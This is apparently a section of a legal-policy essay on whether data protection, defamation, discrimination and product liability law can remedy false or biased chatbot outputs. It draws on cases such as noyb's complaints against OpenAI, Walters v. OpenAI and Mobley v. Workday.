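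The privacy organisation noyb, founded by the Austrian lawyer Max Schrems, has tested these rights twice. noyb's *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can’t correct it* (2024) describes an April 2024 complaint to the Austrian regulator about a public figure, whom Fortune (2024) identified as Schrems. ChatGPT repeatedly got his date of birth wrong. According to noyb, OpenAI replied that it could not correct the date, and that it could block answers to prompts containing his name only by blocking everything else about him too. noyb also complained that OpenAI had not disclosed what data it held on him or where the data came from. Models tend to invent arbitrary facts such as birthdays, so the wrong date may not have come from any page in the training data.

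The second complaint is much closer to the councillor's case. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian, asked ChatGPT who he was. According to noyb's *AI hallucinations* (2025), it replied that he had murdered two of his children, had tried to murder a third and was serving 21 years in prison. None of this had happened, but the answer correctly gave his home town and the number and sex of his children. In March 2025 noyb asked Norway's regulator to fine OpenAI and order it to delete the output and adjust the model. The BBC's *Man files complaint after ChatGPT said he killed his children* quotes OpenAI's response that the complaint concerned an older version and that ChatGPT had since gained online search. noyb accepts that ChatGPT stopped repeating the story, but argues that the false information may remain inside the model and that hiding it does not satisfy the law.

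This argument assumes that a model stores such information. Hamburg's data protection authority argued in 2024 that language models do not store personal data, and that people's rights therefore apply to what a chatbot produces but not to the model. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, took a middle position that December, saying that each model should be assessed separately.

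In *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals*, Jansen asks whether an invented statement about a real person is personal data, and suggests that it depends on whether the statement appears fictional or factual. An accusation of bribery in reply to a plain question would surely appear factual, so the objection that it isn't personal data probably wouldn't defeat the councillor's case.

A warning that the chatbot can make mistakes is not a full defence. Silicon Republic's *ChatGPT still not meeting EU data accuracy standards, says EDPB* (2024) quotes the European Data Protection Board's ChatGPT taskforce, which found that OpenAI's transparency measures were helpful but "not sufficient to comply with the data accuracy principle". The law firm William Fry notes that under the GDPR, OpenAI, which knows what is in the data, has to prove that its measures work.

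Complainants have had difficulty getting a decision. The Austrian regulator first tried to settle the birthday complaint, then concluded that Austria could not decide it alone. noyb's log of the case, *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, shows that a complaints unit of the Irish regulator had it from January 2025 and that it was still pending that December. Ireland has also taken over Holmen's complaint. noyb still listed it as pending in November 2026, twenty months after filing, and the last event in the log for that complaint is from June 2025.

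Both cases went to Ireland because of the GDPR's "one-stop shop", under which the regulator in the country of a company's main EU establishment takes the lead. The same rule led the Court of Rome to annul, in March 2026, a €15 million fine that Italy's regulator had imposed on OpenAI in November 2024. ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority’s order* (2026) explains that Ireland had recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary nine months before the fine, so the court ruled that Italy should have handed over the case. The court never examined whether OpenAI had broken the law. The alleged breaches included training without a legal basis and failing to report a data breach, but not inaccuracy. *Establish, Then Escape?*, a commentary that disputes the court's reasoning, describes the penalty as the only GDPR fine imposed over the launch of a generative AI system.

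None of these delays came from the difficulty of tracing an error to its source. The GDPR gives the councillor a right that doesn't depend on tracing the error, but nobody has yet shown that this right can be used to remove a false statement from a model.

### Suing for defamation

Defamation law protects people against false statements that damage their reputation. Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, was one of the first people to threaten a chatbot's developer with a defamation suit. In 2023 he learned that ChatGPT was falsely describing him as having gone to prison for his part in a bribery scandal, which he had helped to expose as a whistleblower. Many accurate pages contained his name alongside the names of people accused of bribery, so the model could have produced the falsehood from true text. Hood dropped his planned lawsuit in 2024 without a ruling.

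*Walters v. OpenAI* was the first such case to produce a substantial American judgment. Mark Walters is a radio host who campaigns for gun rights. When a journalist, Fred Riehl, asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit, it wrongly stated that Walters was accused of embezzling money from a gun-rights foundation. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025 on three separate grounds, which Goldman (2025) explains in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*.

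The court first held that the answer wasn't defamatory in the circumstances. Riehl knew that ChatGPT invented things, had seen warnings about it, and was using a version whose training data ended before the lawsuit began. He established within 90 minutes that the accusation was false. The court also found that Walters had suffered no damage, as he had admitted.

The remaining ground was fault. An ordinary person suing for defamation in the United States generally has to prove at least negligence. Walters argued that OpenAI was negligent to release a chatbot that it knew would make things up. The court replied that this would amount to strict liability (liability without fault), and that no developer could then operate a language model, however careful it was. Walters needed evidence of what a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have done and how OpenAI fell short. He offered none,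 and he did not challenge the expert who called OpenAI's precautions "industry-leading".

As a public figure, Walters also had to prove "actual malice". The law firm Loeb & Loeb (2025) explains that this requires clear and convincing evidence that OpenAI knew the statement was false or was aware it was probably false. An American councillor suing over an accusation of bribery in office would face the same test, which is hard to meet when no employee had read the sentence before the chatbot produced it.

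Goldman considers the case so weak that it settles little. He also criticises judging OpenAI by the industry's usual practice, since a company that large more or less sets that practice. The councillor's claim could be stronger in at least two respects. A resident who believed the chatbot is a better witness than a journalist who didn't, and if the accusation kept appearing after the councillor complained, the company could no longer say it didn't know.

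The secrecy of training data matters in a case like this because the councillor would need the company's records to show that its precautions fell short. A court can order the company to hand them over, but only if the case reaches that stage and the company kept them.

Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, has in one sense got further than Walters did. He sued Google over false statements its AI had generated about him, and Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports that Google failed in July 2026 to have the case thrown out. The ruling requires Google to defend itself but doesn't find it liable. Starbuck had earlier sued Meta over false claims from its chatbot. They settled in August 2025, and Starbuck agreed to advise Meta on political bias in its AI. The settlement gave him some influence over the company, but no court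 examined how the falsehoods arose.

A court in Munich took a different approach in June 2026, after Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries above its search results, falsely linked two publishers to scams. *Google is liable for its AI Overviews, German court rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the court treated the summaries as Google's own words and held the company liable for them. Google is contesting the ruling, according to *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026). Techdirt's *German Court Says Google Is Liable For False Claims* (2026) calls the judgment ground-breaking, since there are still few rulings on such questions.

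If the words count as Google's own, the company can't shift responsibility onto the websites that its software summarised, and the publishers don't have to find out which site was the source. German law also lets people get a court order against the repetition of a false factual claim without proving fault. The councillor would have a much better chance in Germany than in Georgia, and the difference doesn't depend on how much either court could learn about the training data.

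### A legal duty to tell the truth

Defamation and data protection law cover a false statement only if it is about a person. Most false statements by chatbots are about something else, such as a chemical reaction or the date of a battle. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024) address these in *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?*, where they use the term "careless speech" for confident and plausible output that contains factual errors, misleading references or biased information. Each mistake may be too small to sue over, but they argue that together the mistakes gradually damage science, education and the shared knowledge that democracies rely on.

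In "Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?" (2024), Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell found only limited duties of truth in European law, which apply to particular sectors. None of the laws they examined, including the AI Act and the rules for online platforms, requires the developer of a general-purpose chatbot to make it truthful. They propose creating such a duty, modelled on the duties of scientists, teachers, archivists and librarians, whose work gives them a special responsibility for knowledge. Developers would have to reduce "careless speech", meaning plausible, confident answers that contain errors or bias, and use open, democratic processes to decide how to align their models with the truth.

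Their main legal precedent is a German case about Google's autocomplete. When people typed a businessman's name, Google suggested adding the words for "Scientology" and "fraud". Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled in 2013 that the suggestions were Google's own content, even though software had derived them from other people's searches. But Google did not have to check suggestions in advance, and became liable only if it failed to act after someone reported an unlawful one. The ruling would help the councillor, who can complain, but it is a weak basis for a duty covering errors that no particular person has a reason to report.

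Under the proposal, someone would have to decide what is true. A rule that let a ministry decide would be dangerous in a country like Russia, where the official account of the war in Ukraine is false. Wachter and colleagues call for an open process, which partly addresses this danger, although a majority can also be wrong about a fact. The danger is smaller if the duty covers only matters that can be checked, such as whether a cited court case exists. In the United States, the constitutional protection of speech would make even a narrow duty hard to enforce.

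Another worry is that developers would make their models refuse too many questions. A duty to be right every time would have that effect, and the Georgia court's objection to strict liability would apply to it. A duty of care could be less strict, requiring a developer to measure how often its model gives false answers, publish the results, and train the model to answer "I don't know" instead of guessing. Regulators could check most of this from the model's outputs and would need the training data only to find out why a developer's results were poor.

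### Judging discrimination by its results

Discrimination law has a longer history of dealing with decisions that nobody can fully explain. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), a power company required a high-school diploma and minimum test scores for its better jobs. These requirements excluded far more Black workers than white ones, and the company could not show that the requirements were related to job performance. The US Supreme Court ruled them unlawful regardless of the company's intent.

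A hiring practice has a disparate impact when it produces worse results for a protected group. Under American employment law, the applicant must first show this impact. The employer can then defend the practice by showing that it is related to the job and necessary for the business. If the employer succeeds, the applicant can still win by identifying a less harmful alternative that the employer refused to adopt.

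None of these steps requires the applicant to know what data a model learned from, because the legal test is whether the scoring tool causes a gap between groups, not why. Normally the applicant has to identify which part of the hiring process is responsible for the gap, but if the parts can't be separated for analysis, the applicant can challenge the process as a whole. Congress wrote that exception in 1991, long before large language models, but it fits them well.

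*Mobley v. Workday* is testing how this applies to hiring software. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's recruitment platform and was turned down every time. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he had applied. He sued Workday rather than the employers, and Workday argued that its customers made the decisions. In July 2024 a federal judge in California let the disparate-impact claims proceed, reasoning that Workday could count as the employers' agent if they had delegated the job of rejecting candidates to its software. In May 2025 she allowed other applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim. Workday had told the court that its software was used to reject 1.1 billion applications in the relevant period.

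These rulings let the case go ahead but did not decide whether Workday's tools discriminate. They weaken the many-hands barrier, because a company that supplies the same tool to thousands of employers may have to answer for it directly. Mobley got this far without the training data because the pattern of rejections plausibly pointed to the software. It is an open question whether the same reasoning would apply to the developer of a general-purpose model used in another company's hiring tool.

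Proving the gap is harder than alleging it. Laws against discrimination generally protect race and not dialect as such, and this can hide the effect. Suppose that half of all white applicants to the shops score at least seven. Half of the minority applicants who write in standard English do so too, but only 20% of those who write in the dialect. If a quarter of the minority applicants write in the dialect, the success rate for the whole group is

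0.75 × 50% + 0.25 × 20% = 42.5%

That is 85% of the white rate. American agencies have long used a rule of thumb that a rate below 80% of the highest group's suggests a disparate impact, so the tool would pass, even though it cuts dialect writers' chance of an interview by more than half. A statistical test would detect the disparity better, because with 1,000 applicants in each group, a gap of 7.5 percentage points would arise by chance less than once in a thousand times. But the rejected applicant can't run that test, because only the shops and their supplier have the scores. Many people in the applicant's position don't even know that software scored them.

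The shops could also try to justify the penalty by arguing that staff need standard English to serve customers. A court might accept that for some jobs but not others. Public enforcement in the United States has weakened since April 2025, when President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority, though individuals can still sue.

European courts have gone further in holding secrecy against employers. In the *Danfoss* case of 1989, the EU's highest court ruled that a Danish company whose workers couldn't see how it calculated their pay supplements had to prove that its system was not discriminatory if women earned less than men on average across a fairly large number of employees. In *Meister* (2012), the same court held that a rejected applicant has no right to see the successful candidate's file, but that an employer's refusal to disclose anything can count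 against it. If a company scores applicants with a model it can't explain, its ignorance of how the model works might therefore help an applicant who sues it for discrimination.

### Liability without tracing

Strict liability removes the need to prove fault. Cooper and colleagues recommend it for harms that many people contribute to, because victims are otherwise left to bear the harm as if it were bad luck. They would hold whoever is best able to prevent the harm liable, which would also give that party a reason to take extra care.

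The EU's revised Product Liability Directive does this for some kinds of harm. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and explicitly counts software, including AI systems, as a product. Free and open-source software developed outside any commercial activity is exempt. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused them damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A developer whose model forms part of a defective product can be liable alongside the company that built the product, if the model caused the defect. The injured person can claim the full amount from either company, leaving the two to divide the cost between them, and no contract can take that right away.

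The directive also makes it easier to prove a defect and its effects:

- A claimant who presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order disclosure of relevant evidence. The court has to limit this to what is necessary and proportionate, and protect trade secrets.
- If the defendant doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective.
- If proof is still excessively difficult because the product is technically complex, the claimant needs to show only that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. The court then presumes it.

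The defendant can rebut each presumption. This is much easier for a developer with good records than for one that never documented its data, so the developer bears the consequences of documentation debt instead of the victim. The recitals, which explain how to interpret the directive, add that a claimant need not explain how an AI system works or why that makes causation hard to prove.

This is the clearest sign that a legal system can impose consequences without tracing a fault through the training data. But it would do little for either of the two invented victims. The directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), property damage and the loss of personal data files, but not damage to reputation. Its recitals exclude discrimination and purely financial loss as grounds for a claim. They also exclude information as such from the definition of a product,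 so it is uncertain whether a false sentence from a chatbot counts as a software defect or only as bad information.

A companion proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have eased the burden of proof in claims based on fault, potentially including discrimination claims. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

The Georgia court's objection applies less to this kind of strict liability than it might seem, because the directive makes a manufacturer liable only for a product that is less safe than people are entitled to expect, not for every mistake. A court would still have to decide how many false answers, and what kinds, people should put up with. That brings back some of the argument about reasonable care, though the claimant no longer needs to know what went on inside the company.

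### Unclear causes and weak remedies

The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights is less optimistic about existing law. Its report *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (September 2026) lists the difficulty of identifying the cause of harm and the lack of an effective remedy among the problems with current protections. The committee found that AI systems are opaque, that people often don't know one has affected them, and that gaps between the many existing laws and regulators leave some victims without redress. It also criticised large developers' freedom to pass liability on to deployers, who are often less powerful and less able to spot a risk or prevent harm.

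In the hiring case, the applicant would most naturally sue the shops, which chose the tool and hold the scores. If the shops lost, their contract might prevent them from recovering any of the damages from the developer. Other employers would go on using the same model, and each applicant they rejected would have to bring a new claim. The Joint Committee on Human Rights, much like Cooper and colleagues, wants responsibility to lie with whoever is best able to prevent the harm. It called for a dedicated AI Bill and a new regulator. According to Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*, the government's deadline for responding has passed without any commitments.

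*Written evidence (RAI0087) submitted to the Joint Committee on Human Rights* recommended a "reverse burden of proof" for victims of algorithmic discrimination. British equality law already has a version of this. Once a claimant has established facts from which a court could infer discrimination, the employer has to disprove it. The applicant's difficulty is getting those facts in the first place, and a reversed burden helps with that only if it applies before the applicant has seen any scores. It also can't help people who never learn that they have a claim.

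Winning damages in court doesn't change the model's parameters. It gives the company a reason to act, but the cheapest response may be crude. In late 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT broke off whenever an answer would have included Brian Hood's name. This blocked the false accusation, but also any accurate account of his role as a whistleblower.

Courts and regulators can order remedies other than money. In 2021, the US Federal Trade Commission made the photo app company Everalbum delete face-recognition models because it had built them from users' photos without proper consent. Deletion works when the fault affects the whole model, but it would be disproportionate for one false sentence. Methods for making a model unlearn specific content remain unreliable, so a judge who ordered a developer to remove only that sentence could not be sure that the developer had complied.

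Even repairing a model does not always require tracing the source of the fault. Kondapally and colleagues used further training to reduce dialect bias in some settings without finding out where it had come from. A court could order the shops' supplier to do the same and to report the results of regular paired tests. The councillor is in a more precarious position, because if the company never finds out whether the model took the accusation from a web page or generated it without a source, it can block the sentence in its current model but can't rule out that its next model, trained on much the same text, will produce it again.
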